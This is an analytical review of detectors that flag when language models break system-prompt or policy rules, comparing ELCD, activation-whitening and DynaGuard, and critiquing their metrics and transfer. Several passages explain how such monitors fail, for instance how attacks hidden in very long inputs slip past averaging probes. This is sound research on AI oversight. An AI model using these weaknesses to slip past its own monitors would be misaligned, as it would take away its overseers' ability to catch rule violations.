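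A trivial check could flag an answer whenever the user's message contains an instruction. Nobody has reported running this check, but its results follow from the design. It would catch every drifting answer and never flag a normal example. Because the test set has about 320 normal and 320 conflict examples, its false-positive rate could not exceed roughly 50%, which is better than every baseline on every backbone.

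The trivial check's exact false-positive rate depends on how often the backbone follows the user over the system prompt, which Ma and colleagues don't report. If a backbone followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, as Llama-3.1-8B did in the tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 288 of the 320 conflict examples would drift and 32 would comply. The trivial check would then raise 32 false alarms among 352 compliant answers, a rate of 9%. It would match ELCD's false-positive rate if the backbone drifted in 97% of conflicts for Mistral-7B, 94% for Qwen2.5-14B, 93% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 81% for Llama-2-7B and 46% for Phi-3. Llama-3.1-8B came close to the highest of these drift rates.

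A second instruction probably leaves traces that ELCD could use. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), whose data format ELCD follows, found in *Don't Forget the Enjoin* that attention patterns differ substantially between normal prompts and prompts with conflicting instructions. Zeng measured how much the tokens of each constraint contributed to the model's choice of its first answer token. In 25.61% of the conflicts between system and user, the two constraints pushed in opposite directions. The system's constraint had the stronger effect in fewer than half of these cases (10.92% of all prompts). A conflict can therefore be visible inside the model even when the system prompt has the weaker effect, so a detector that picks up the conflict may not detect which instruction the model followed.

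The answer's text sometimes reveals the conflict too. In tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B explicitly commented on the contradiction in 34.3% of its answers to conflicting instructions, compared with 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. A remark like "your two instructions contradict each other" would never appear in a normal example, so ELCD could learn to associate it with drift even when the model goes on to obey the system prompt.

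ELCD's labels discourage this shortcut because they depend on the answer. When a model resists the user's instruction, its answer gets label 0, and flagging it counts as a false alarm. But a backbone that nearly always gives in produces few such answers for the detector to learn from. ELCD also swaps the constraints between the two roles, which keeps the detector from relying on the form of the answer alone. The swap does not hide the second instruction, however, since every conflict example has one in either direction.

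ELCD's PR-AUC is further evidence that it does more than recognise conflicts. The trivial check can't rank one conflict example above another, so its PR-AUC would roughly equal the share of conflicts that end in drift. If that share were 90%, the check's PR-AUC would be about 90%, well below ELCD's 99% or more. This argument is weaker for a backbone that drifts in nearly every conflict, and the PR-AUC values it relies on have a separate problem.

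The paper doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate for compliant answers to conflicting requests. Suppose that half of the conflict examples ended in drift. The test set would then contain 160 drifting answers, 160 compliant answers to conflicting requests and 320 normal ones. If ELCD never flagged a normal example, its overall false-alarm rate of 15.70% on Llama-2-7B would mean that it flagged 47% of the compliant answers to conflicting requests. A developer would want to know this, because ELCD would then be little better than random guessing on answers where the model had correctly followed its system instructions despite a conflict. Ma and colleagues could calculate the separate rate from the scores they already have.

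Balp-Straffon and colleagues came close to this control by training and testing their probes only on conflicts, in which each side won equally often. Detecting that a conflict was present could not help those probes, but they still beat the metadata baseline. ELCD may well use the same kind of information about which side won, but we can't tell how much from its overall scores.

The normal examples could also make ELCD look worse than it is, because they are labeled compliant even when the model breaks the constraint unprompted. Correctly flagging such an answer would count as a false alarm. This would raise the false-positive rate for a backbone that often misses length limits on its own, as Phi-3 may.

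### Two measures that do not fit together

PR-AUC and FPR95 come from the same ranking, so each limits the other. On Phi-3, ELCD has flagged 35.11% of the compliant answers by the time it has caught 95% of the drifting ones. Suppose that the test set contains equal numbers of both. The best possible ranking then begins with 95% of the drifting answers, all at 100% precision. Next come 35.11% of the compliant answers, followed immediately by the remaining 5% of the drifting ones. Over that last stretch, the precision at recall $r$ is

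$$\frac{r}{r + 0.3511},$$

which rises from 73.0% at $r = 0.95$ to 74.0% at $r = 1$ and averages 73.5%. PR-AUC can therefore be at most

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.735 = 0.987.$$

Ma and colleagues report 99.46% for Phi-3, which is above this limit. The value reported for Llama-2-7B, 99.67%, is also above its limit of 99.3%. Both gaps are far too large to come from rounding.

Under the paper's labels, only conflict examples can drift, and they make up half of the data. Assuming that half of the answers drift is therefore the most generous assumption, and the limits would be lower if fewer did. The table gives the limits for test sets in which 50% and 25% of the answers drift.

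| Backbone | Reported PR-AUC | Highest possible, 50% drift | Highest possible, 25% drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.83 | 99.87 | 99.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.14 | 99.74 | 99.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.27 | 99.69 | 99.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.67 | 99.31 | 98.37 |
| Phi-3-mini | 99.46 | 98.68 | 97.40 |

At 25% drift, four of the five reported values would be impossible.

One possible explanation is that the test set had a different proportion of drifted answers from the one the paper describes. The figures for Phi-3 would be consistent if at least 75% of the answers drifted, and those for Llama-2-7B if about 70% did. The five baselines on Phi-3 also hint at this. Their PR-AUC is between 86% and 90%, but their FPR95 is between 90% and 98%, close to the 95% of a random ranking. A random ranking would produce both results if nearly nine in ten answers drifted. A detector could also produce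 them with balanced classes if it ranked most violations well and a few very badly, but it would be odd for all five to do so.

The problem could also lie in how the measures were calculated. If the PR-AUC treated compliance as the class to detect, the numbers for Phi-3 would be possible as long as no more than about a fifth of the answers drifted. The two measures might also come from different training runs, versions of the network or subsets of the data, or the table might contain a copying error.

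The reported 99.46% for Phi-3 is also too high to be an AUROC mistaken for a PR-AUC, which would be an easy slip because the table's heading is just "AUC". The 5% of drifting answers that ELCD catches last all rank below 35.11% of the compliant ones, so AUROC can be at most 1 − 0.05 × 0.3511 = 98.2%, whatever the mix of drifting and compliant answers.

It is also unclear how the data was split. An anonymous earlier draft of the paper by Ma and colleagues reports the same results to two decimals for ELCD and all five baselines, but it describes using 60% of the data for training and 40% for testing, while the published version describes a 70/10/20 split. Test sets of 1,280 and 640 examples would be unlikely to give identical numbers for six detectors on five models, so at least one description is probably wrong. This matters because a 60/40 split leaves no separate data for choosing the best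 version of the network or setting the threshold.

ELCD may still work, since a false-positive rate of 2.67% or 5.27% would be a strong result even if the PR-AUC reported with it were slightly off. Publishing the test scores and labels would let anyone recompute both measures and settle whether the reported figures are correct.

### From the test set to a working threshold

Ma and colleagues don't report how many violations ELCD catches at the threshold they chose on the validation data, or how many of its flags are correct at that threshold. FPR95 can't replace these figures, because finding the threshold that catches exactly 95% of the violations in a test set requires the test labels, and a developer doesn't have such labels for live traffic.

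A developer would have to estimate that threshold from a labeled sample. ELCD's validation set has 320 examples, of which at most about 160 can drift, so a threshold that catches 95% of the drifting answers depends on the eight or so that score lowest. Even with 160 drifting answers, the true catch rate could be several points above or below 95% by chance.

The false-positive rates are based on small numbers of false alarms as well. With 640 test examples, the 2.67% on Mistral-7B corresponds to between 9 and 17 false alarms. If there were 9, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1.4% to 5%. In a service with 1% drift, the share of flags that are correct could then be from 16% to 41%, instead of the 26% calculated above. The interval doesn't include the variation between training runs, which is unknown because all the results come from a single random seed.

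The five backbones date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may give ELCD fewer drifting answers to learn from. In tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the best model followed the system prompt in 96% of conflicts. If a backbone did so at that rate on ELCD's data, the 1,600 conflict examples would produce about 64 drifting answers. About 45 would go into the training set and about 13 into the test set, which is too few for a meaningful FPR95.

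## Measuring distance from compliant examples instead of training on violations

A detector that learned only from compliant answers would not be limited by a shortage of answers that break the system instructions. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) come close to such a detector in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*. They measure where the hidden states of compliant conversations lie and flag a new conversation if its hidden state is too far from them.

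This method is meant to detect any violation of an organisation's policy, a list of rules for its chatbot such as a ban on discussing religion or a limit on discounts. Policy violations are a broader category than response drift because they can occur even when the user doesn't ask for anything that conflicts with the policy.

### From compliant examples to a distance

For each rule, Rachmil and colleagues had GPT-4o write a user's question and two responses, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. They generated 100 examples for each category of policy, such as brand reputation or health privacy. They used only the rule-following responses from 80% of the examples to define the compliant region, and both responses from the remaining 20% to choose a layer and a threshold.

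An open-weight model then processes each compliant conversation, and the software saves the last token's state $x$ at every layer. For each layer it computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these states. The covariance matrix can be written as

$$\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, called principal components, along which the compliant states are uncorrelated. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each of them. Whitening subtracts the mean from a state, measures the remainder along each component and divides by the standard deviation there. The score $s$ is the length of the resulting vector:

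$$y = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x-\mu), \qquad s = \lVert y \rVert.$$

Squaring the score shows that it is a standard statistical measure, the Mahalanobis distance:

$$s^2 = (x-\mu)^\top U \Lambda^{-1} U^\top (x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

The last step holds because $U\Lambda^{-1}U^\top$ is the inverse of $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis distance is the square root of the right-hand side, so it equals $s$.

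Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, uncorrelated among compliant conversations, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Whitening then divides deviations from the mean by the standard deviations, 2 and 0.5. A new state that deviates by (2, 1) becomes (1, 2) and scores $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. The Mahalanobis formula gives the same score, since 2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 5. A deviation of (1, 2) is equally long before whitening, but it becomes (0.5, 4) and scores about 4.03, because it lies mostly in the direction where compliant states hardly vary.

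Unlike ELCD's energy, this score is linked to probability. If compliant states follow a normal distribution, their density at a state with score $s$ is proportional to $e^{-s^2/2}$, so a high score means the state is rare among compliant conversations.

### Why only 15 components

The states of 80 examples can vary in at most 79 directions around their mean. Each of Llama-3.1-8B's states has 4,096 numbers, so the measured variance is zero in at least 4,017 directions, and the whitening formula would divide by zero. Rachmil and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the 15 components with the largest variance.

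This discards the directions to which the full Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight. If we kept only the larger component in the two-dimensional example, the deviation (2, 1) would score 1 and the deviation (1, 2) would score 0.5, so the state that is more unusual under the full distance would get the lower score. A violation that moves the hidden state only in the discarded directions does not change the score.

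Keeping fewer components worked better in practice. On their main benchmark, Rachmil and colleagues got an F1 score of 82.2% with whitening and 67.2% with a plain Mahalanobis distance for Qwen2.5-7B, and 74.3% and 65.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They don't explain how the plain version dealt with the zero variances. It probably did worse because 80 examples give unreliable estimates of the small variances, and dividing by a small, unreliable number magnifies noise.

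The exact number of components matters less. With Llama-3.1-8B, F1 stayed between 72.4% and 76.7% as the number varied from 10 to 50.

### Results on DynaBench

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, DynaBench. DynaBench's test set has 543 conversations between a user and a business's chatbot. Each comes with a policy of 1 to 91 rules (the median is 10) and a label for whether the chatbot broke any of them. People wrote a short description of each conversation, including how the chatbot breaks or keeps the policy, and used language models to help write the dialogue.

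In one conversation, a landscaping company's chatbot is required to grant any requested discount of up to 15% and refuse anything larger. The chatbot quotes $10,005, then refuses the user's offer of $8,504.25, which is exactly 15% less. This violates the policy because the chatbot is too strict with the user, not because it gives in.

Hoover and colleagues also trained DynaGuard, a group of language models that take a policy and a conversation as text and output a verdict. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 40,000 DynaBench training conversations and 40,000 examples from safety datasets, then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 more.

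| Detector | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0% |
| Whitening | Qwen3-8B | 78.4% |
| Whitening | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% |
| Whitening | Gemma-2-9B | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuned model | DynaGuard-8B | 73.1% |
| Prompted judge | GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% |
| Whitening | Mistral-7B | 66.8% |
| Linear probe, all categories together | Qwen3-8B | 63.8% |
| Flag every conversation | none | about 63% |
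| Prompted judge | Qwen3-8B | 60.7% |
| Linear probe, one per category | Qwen3-8B | 44.7% |

The whitening scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ from the 82.2% and 74.3% in the comparison with the plain Mahalanobis distance, and Rachmil and colleagues don't explain why. Either way, whitening on Qwen2.5-7B scores well above DynaGuard-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B it leads by between one and three points, which could easily be chance with 543 conversations.

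The row for flagging every conversation is a calculation, not a reported result. The error rates that Rachmil and colleagues give for each category imply that a little under half of the items are violations. A detector that flagged everything would catch every violation with a precision of about 46%, which gives an F1 of about 63%. Both linear probes are therefore useless at the thresholds tested, and whitening on Mistral-7B is only slightly better than flagging everything.

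The probes were trained on the same examples as whitening, so their failure is some evidence that measuring distance works better when labeled data is scarce. But each probe had to fit thousands of weights, while whitening used only 15 directions. Training a probe on the same 15 directions would show whether the advantage comes from measuring distance or from using fewer dimensions.

GPT-4o-mini is also a weak baseline. Rachmil and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on DynaBench before using it to check their generated examples, and it got 96% of the labels right. Whitening gets about 87% right on its best model, calculated from the error rates by category.

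### False alarms by category

F1 does not show how many compliant conversations the detector flags. The table shows the five largest categories and two others of interest. The figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B, since they match its overall score best.

| Category | Share of the data | Compliant items flagged | Violations missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User experience | 19.7% | 15% | 12% | 0.85 |
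| Content controls | 19.4% | 16% | 8% | 0.84 |
| Regulations | 15.7% | 14% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Tool use | 15.3% | 16% | 8% | 0.85 |
| Brand reputation | 10.6% | 17% | 8% | 0.86 |
| HIPAA | 8.5% | 41% | 3% | 0.89 |
| Transactions | 0.5% | 83% | 0% | 0.67 |

The detector has one of its better F1 scores on HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, although it flags 41% of the compliant items. These false alarms barely lower the score because about two-thirds of the HIPAA items are violations and F1 doesn't count compliant items that are correctly left unflagged.

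Across all categories, the detector catches about 93% of violations and flags about 17% of compliant items. If 1% of conversations broke the policy, about 5% of its flags would be correct, close to the 6% calculated for ELCD on Llama-2-7B. Rachmil and colleagues acknowledge they have not systematically tested thresholds with low false-positive rates.

The figures for transactions cannot come from 543 conversations, because a false-positive rate of 83% requires at least six compliant items and 0.5% of 543 is fewer than three. Rachmil and colleagues may have counted each of the chatbot's turns separately, since the test set has about 2,060 turns. If they also computed their main F1 scores this way, those scores are not directly comparable with DynaGuard's.

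### One compliant region or several

Fitting a separate transform for each of the 12 categories, instead of one for all of them, raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.84. Compliant conversations about landscaping prices and medical records have little in common, so a single region that covers both has to be wide enough to include many violations.

F1 rose from 67% with one group to 82% with four, then fell to 76% with eight and 75% with 12. The choice of grouping can therefore change F1 by more than the gap between whitening on Llama-3.1-8B and DynaGuard. A developer would need to find a good grouping before seeing the test results.

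When a system uses several groups of compliant examples, it assigns each new conversation to one by comparing the conversation's hidden state with each group's mean. If it chooses the wrong group, the score measures the conversation's distance from the wrong kind of compliance.

### How far the method is "training-free"

Rachmil and colleagues use "training-free" to mean that they don't fine-tune a model or use gradient-based optimisation. They acknowledge that the method still needs labeled examples for calibration. But estimating a mean and 15 principal components is also learning from data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method estimates 65,536 numbers per category, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

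Rachmil and colleagues also need violating examples to choose the layer that best separates violations from compliant conversations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the best one varies by category. The AUROC peaked in a middle or late layer for most categories, including transactions (0.98 in a late layer), but for information leakage it peaked at 0.93 in an early layer.

Choosing the threshold also requires examples of violations. Rachmil and colleagues choose the threshold with the largest difference between the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. For the ten made-up photosynthesis answers, this difference is 58 points at a threshold of 0.60 and 50 points at both 0.80 and 0.30, so 0.60 is the best of the three. Unlike F1, this criterion doesn't depend on how common violations are, so the threshold won't become stricter when they are rare.

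A test on records of AI agents serving airline customers shows how much the threshold matters. Rachmil and colleagues took 25 records that broke the airline's rules and 25 that didn't from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The AUROC was 0.87, but with the threshold from their generated examples, F1 was only 0.67. Flagging all 50 records would have given the same score. After they reset the threshold with 14 labeled records, F1 rose to 0.86. They also report an F1 of 0.87 with all 50 records labeled, but that threshold was set on the same data used to test it.

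A developer could use only compliant examples by fixing the layer in advance and setting the threshold so that, say, 5% of held-out compliant conversations exceed it. Rachmil and colleagues mention adjusting the threshold for a target false-positive rate but don't report results for a version that uses only compliant examples.

The need for examples also makes the comparison with DynaGuard uneven. Hoover and colleagues kept the rules in DynaGuard's training data separate from those in the test set. Rachmil and colleagues generated their examples from DynaBench's policies, and the 15% discount rule appears in both their calibration data and a test conversation. This overlap is fair in practice, because a developer knows the rules in advance. But adding an unfamiliar rule may require new examples for whitening, while DynaGuard needs only the rule's text.

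Rachmil and colleagues took the DynaGuard and judge scores from Hoover and colleagues' paper instead of running the models again, and they copied at least one figure incorrectly. They give 20.9% for LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, but in the original paper that is WildGuard's score and LlamaGuard-3 scored 13.1%. The mistake doesn't affect the ranking.

### Using a model that did not write the conversation

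For whitening, Rachmil and colleagues ran the finished DynaBench conversations through five models, none of which had written them, and computed the score from each model's hidden states. They call a model in this role a surrogate.

The surrogate's states encode the text, so they can't show what the chatbot that wrote the answer "intended", or whether its own states represented the rule before the violation. Rachmil and colleagues begin by asking whether compliance is more directly reflected in a model's "internal decision process" than in its text. Their DynaBench results can't answer this, because the surrogate didn't decide what to write. The results are consistent with the companion study by Heo and colleagues, where probes detected plainly wrong answers that GPT-4 had written.

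The same limit applies to their explanation for the differences between models. They observe that models with better results on safety benchmarks also separate violations from compliance more clearly, and suggest that better-aligned models have more distinguishable states. Mistral-7B does worst on both measures. But as a surrogate, it is representing a conversation it didn't produce, so its score may reflect how well it represents long dialogues rather than how readily it follows rules. Five models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

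Rachmil and colleagues also applied whitening to the hidden states of the DynaGuard models. It reached an F1 of 77.6% on the smallest model and 80.6% on the largest, compared with 65.2% and 73.1% for the models' own written verdicts. They conclude that the hidden states contain more information about the policy than the verdicts express. This may be true, but whitening also used examples for each category and a calibrated threshold, which the written verdicts did not, so the gain doesn't come from the hidden states alone.

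A developer who rents a closed model without access to its hidden states can run a small open-weight model over each finished conversation as a surrogate and use its states instead. In principle, little is lost, because whether an answer breaks a rule depends on the rule and the text, not on how the chatbot produced it.

Whitening adds 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per conversation when the chatbot's own hidden states are available, but 0.92 to 0.98 seconds with a surrogate, which requires an extra pass through another model. All the DynaBench F1 scores come from surrogates, so none were measured in the faster setting. Rachmil and colleagues don't report accuracy for a model checking answers that it wrote itself.

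### Which violations each method should miss

ELCD and whitening need different data and should therefore fail in different places.

| | ELCD | Whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 2,240 for training, compliant and drifting | 100 per policy category, a fifth of them for layer and threshold |
| Who wrote the answers | the backbone | GPT-4o |
| Source of labels | a verifier | GPT-4o's instructions to write a good and a bad response |
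| Hidden states | last layer, final token joined to the answer's mean | chosen layer, last token only |
| What raises the score | resemblance to drifting answers | distance from compliant ones |

ELCD's ranking loss can give weight to any direction in the hidden states that separates drift from compliance, even one along which compliant answers hardly vary. It should therefore do better on small violations of a familiar rule, though not necessarily on unfamiliar ones. Ma and colleagues say their tests may not cover complex policies about meaning or multi-turn conversations, which make up most of DynaBench.

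Whitening should be better at catching violations that look unlike any compliant example, such as a paragraph of prose where every compliant example is JSON. For the same reason, it should also raise false alarms on unusual but permitted answers. GPT-4o's calibration examples are mostly single exchanges, so a long conversation might seem unusual just because of its length. Rachmil and colleagues found no sign of this in the F1 scores, which were 0.91 for conversations of six or more turns and 0.85 for those of three or fewer. They don't report separate false-positive rates, so a larger share of violations among the long conversations could also explain the difference.

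Violations that closely resemble compliance should be the hardest for whitening to detect. In the landscaping conversation, an offer of $8,504 instead of $8,504.25 would be a discount of just over 15%, so the chatbot would be right to refuse it. The 25-cent difference reverses the label but should barely change the hidden state. Rachmil and colleagues print the conversation with $8,504 but still call the refusal a violation.

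In another DynaBench conversation, a gym's chatbot must not reveal members' appointment times. The user asks for morning slots if a certain member has a session on August 15, and afternoon slots otherwise. The chatbot offers 9 and 10 a.m., which reveals that the member has a session that day. The reply looks like ordinary scheduling, so the last token's state would reveal the violation only if the surrogate had inferred what the reply implied.

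Training on text does not remove this difficulty. DynaGuard-8B was wrong on 53.4% of the conversations that require counting and 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules. Rachmil and colleagues break down their method's errors by business category, not by type of difficulty, so it is unclear from their figures whether whitening does better on such cases.

Nobody has reported testing ELCD and whitening on the same data. None of Ma and colleagues' five baselines is a distance method, although the compliant answers in their training set would be enough to fit one to the vectors ELCD uses.

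## Whether detectors carry over to new constraints and new models

Developers reword their rules, add new ones and replace their models, so the conditions a detector was trained for rarely last. Ma and colleagues conclude that ELCD generalises to new conflicts. "Generalises" can mean four different things here, and a detector may succeed at one and fail at another.

| What changes | Example | Tested for response drift? |
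|---|---|---|
| Wording | the same JSON rule in other words, or in a much longer conversation | not reported |
| Constraint type | a detector trained on JSON and word counts has to check a translation task | yes, ELCD on three held-out tasks |
| Backbone, with retraining | training a new detector of the same design on another model's hidden states | yes, ELCD on five backbones |
| Backbone, without retraining | using a detector trained on Llama-2-7B to check Mistral-7B | not reported |

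The best evidence about the two untested kinds comes from probes that detect other things, such as made-up facts or requests for help with cyberattacks.

### ELCD on held-out tasks

Ma and colleagues trained ELCD on its usual eight families of constraints and tested it on three tasks from *IHEval*. In verb extraction, the system instruction is to list the verbs in the user's text, and the conflicting instruction is to give a Spanish translation. In translation, the system instruction is to translate into Spanish, and the conflicting instruction is to solve a maths problem. In language detection, the model has to identify a text's language. The conflicting instruction always comes at the start of the user's message, before the text the model should process.

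All values in the table are percentages.

| Backbone | PR-AUC, familiar types | PR-AUC, held-out tasks | FPR95, familiar types | FPR95, held-out tasks | Best baseline's FPR95, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.14 | 91.86 | 5.27 | 10.27 | 30.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.27 | 93.55 | 6.45 | 12.89 | 90.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.83 | 87.05 | 2.67 | 16.59 | 74.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.67 | 89.76 | 15.70 | 18.10 | 73.79 |
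| Phi-3-mini | 99.46 | 97.71 | 35.11 | 45.00 | 71.00 |

ELCD did worse on the held-out tasks on every backbone and by both measures, but it still beat all five baselines. Its false-positive rate rose sixfold on Mistral-7B but barely changed on Llama-2-7B.

In Ma and colleagues' table, the baselines' false-alarm rate (FPR95) was lower on the new tasks in 15 of 25 cases, although they write that the baselines clearly degrade on these tasks. For example, Attention Tracker's rate on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 56.14% to 30.31%. The new tasks probably suit injection detectors better, because an instruction placed in front of a text looks more like a prompt injection than an open request for prose does.

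The paper doesn't report how many of the held-out answers drifted, but the false-positive rates allow an estimate. On Phi-3, all six detectors have whole-percentage rates, which suggests that there were exactly 100 compliant answers. On Qwen2.5-14B, one baseline has a rate of 99.86%, which requires at least 690 compliant answers. If both backbones answered the same prompts, at least 85% of Phi-3's answers drifted. A random detector would then score at least 85% on PR-AUC, and two baselines score above 95%, so ELCD's 97.71% on Phi-3 is much less impressive than it looks.

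The same estimate also weakens the earlier doubt that ELCD might detect only the presence of a competing instruction. Conversations without a competing instruction always get the compliant label. Phi-3 gave 100 compliant answers, so the held-out set contained at most 100 such conversations. Qwen2.5-14B must therefore have resisted a competing instruction at least 590 times, and ELCD flagged at most about 12% of those answers while catching 95% of the drift. A detector that recognised only the competing instruction would have flagged them all. This is the best evidence in the paper that ELCD responds to what the model did, although it relies on figures reconstructed from rounded percentages.

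ELCD could still have used a shortcut. If Qwen2.5-14B nearly always complied in language detection but often drifted in verb extraction, a detector could separate compliant from drifting answers by identifying the task. It could also use length, since a correct answer in language detection may be little more than the name of a language. Separate results for each task would show whether ELCD relied on such shortcuts, but Ma and colleagues report only one figure for all three tasks.

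Two of the three tasks also overlap with ELCD's training, since one of its training families contrasts English with French. In verb extraction, a model that follows the user instead of the developer writes Spanish where the developer expected a list of English verbs. In translation, it probably writes English where the developer expected Spanish. Anything ELCD learned about answers in the wrong language might therefore apply to both tasks.

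The labels are also less certain here. IHEval grades verb lists and translations by how much they overlap with a reference answer, so labelling them requires a cut-off below which an answer counts as drift. Ma and colleagues don't give the cut-off they used.

Finally, FPR95 doesn't show whether the threshold carries over to new tasks. Ma and colleagues describe fixing a threshold on the familiar constraints and keeping it for the new tasks, as a developer would have to, but they don't report how many violations ELCD caught with it. The original threshold did not carry over in Rachmil and colleagues' airline test.

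### Why other compliance probes failed to transfer

In the tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, a probe trained on one category of constraint was at or near chance on the others. Some of the gap between this result and ELCD's may come from how the two teams measured success. Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's cut-off. Suppose a probe with a cut-off of 0 scores every system-following answer in a new category between 3 and 4, and every user-following answer between 1 and 2. The order is perfect, so PR-AUC is 100%, but balanced accuracy is only 0.50 because all the scores are above the cut-off. The choice of metric can't explain the whole gap, because some of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes scored well below 0.50, and a shifted cut-off can't cause that if the order is right.

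The position of the hidden state also matters. Their main probes used the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists, while ELCD uses the states of the finished answer. In the held-out tasks, answers that break the system prompt are very different texts from answers that follow it. A solved maths problem in place of a Spanish translation is a much larger mismatch than a numbered list in place of a bulleted one. ELCD may have learned a general signal that an answer doesn't fit its system prompt, which works when the mismatch is large.

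ELCD also learned from eight families at once, whereas a probe trained on a single category can easily rely on features peculiar to that category. But the probes of Heo and colleagues still didn't carry over to new constraints despite varied training data. Ma and colleagues could test whether variety helps ELCD with data they already have, by training on seven families and testing on the eighth, for each family in turn.

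### A warning from hallucination detectors

A detector that can read the finished answer may still not carry over to new constraints or models. Hallucination detectors, which look for made-up facts, often use the finished answer, and researchers have tested them on many more datasets than they have drift detectors. *PARALLAX* compared 22 methods on six datasets and ran the leading ones on 12 models.

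Four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt, so a method can score well by picking up differences in phrasing. To measure this, the study used a control that compares the text of the answers without using hidden states. On the HaluEval dataset, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98, slightly above the 0.96 of the study's own probe. When the model wrote its own answers to the same questions, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62, so most of its apparent performance had come from the way the dataset was built.

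Supervised probes on the upper layers performed best when the prompt did not contain the answers. On HaluBench, two such probes averaged 0.88 over the 12 models, while several established unsupervised methods scored 0.67 or less on the main model. The probes' margin over the text control is uncertain, because the control's score is 0.77 in the results table but about 0.50 in the discussion. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents and human experts label the errors, both probes scored below 0.50.

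Probes usually lost most of their signal on datasets they weren't trained on. The study's probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on other HaluBench examples, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports the same pattern, with near-random results even between similar question-answering tasks.

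How a detector draws its boundary may affect how well it carries over to new constraints and models. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested probes that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. On familiar benchmarks, probes based on the average state of each class did worse than probes with optimised boundaries, with an average AUROC of 0.91 against 0.95. When a difficult benchmark was left out of training, the class-average probes separated safe from unsafe prompts more reliably. ELCD's network is far more flexible than either kind of probe, so it would be useful to compare it on the held-out tasks with a simple detector based on averages, which might do worse on JSON but better on translation.

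A similar text control for drift would train an ordinary text classifier on ELCD's 2,240 labeled conversations, including the system prompts and answers, and test it on the same held-out tasks. Ma and colleagues' two text classifiers cannot replace this control because they never receive the answer. Without it, it is unclear how much of ELCD's held-out performance requires hidden states.

### New wording

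ELCD lists one phrasing for each constraint, such as "Respond in French only". Testing a detector on familiar phrasings can't show how well it works when a developer words the rule differently. Evidence from other probes is mixed.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes for deceptive text had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the writing style changed. After training on varied styles, they scored about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data, but they still failed to carry over from one domain of deception to another. The improvement across styles suggests writing each rule in many ways, which takes little effort, before training a drift detector.

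*Legible Failures* (2026) reports more encouraging results for probes that detect when a model has matched an obligation in its prompt to the wrong entity. A probe trained once and then left unchanged detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models, whether the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed. When two of these changes were combined, the probe was still better on five of the six.

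### Longer inputs in a production system

Detectors carry over less easily to much longer texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. These probes check the user's input, not the model's answer, and the paper lists outputs as future work.

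The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on attacks hidden in large amounts of computer code, with prompts of up to about a million tokens. They set each threshold beforehand on separate data, so these error rates, unlike ELCD's FPR95, include any errors caused by a threshold that doesn't suit the new prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
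|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |
| Sum of highest single-token scores | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 82.14% |

The linear probe went from missing one attack in seven to missing nearly all of them because it averages scores over the whole text. Suppose that ten consecutive tokens of an attack score 5 each and every harmless token scores −1. The average is −0.4 in a text of 100 tokens, but −0.994 in a text of 10,000 tokens, which is almost the same as the −1 of a harmless text. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 5 in both cases.

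Taking a maximum can also cause more false alarms on longer texts, because they have more places where a harmless passage can score high by chance. In the last row of the table, the probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The ten-token version avoided this problem, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times more.

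The average in ELCD's input vector dilutes the signal from a stray digit in the same way. Taking the highest score over short stretches might help with a ban on digits or quotation marks, but not with a 300-word minimum, since no stretch of a 250-word answer breaks that rule on its own. A detector for many kinds of constraint would probably need both the average and the highest score.

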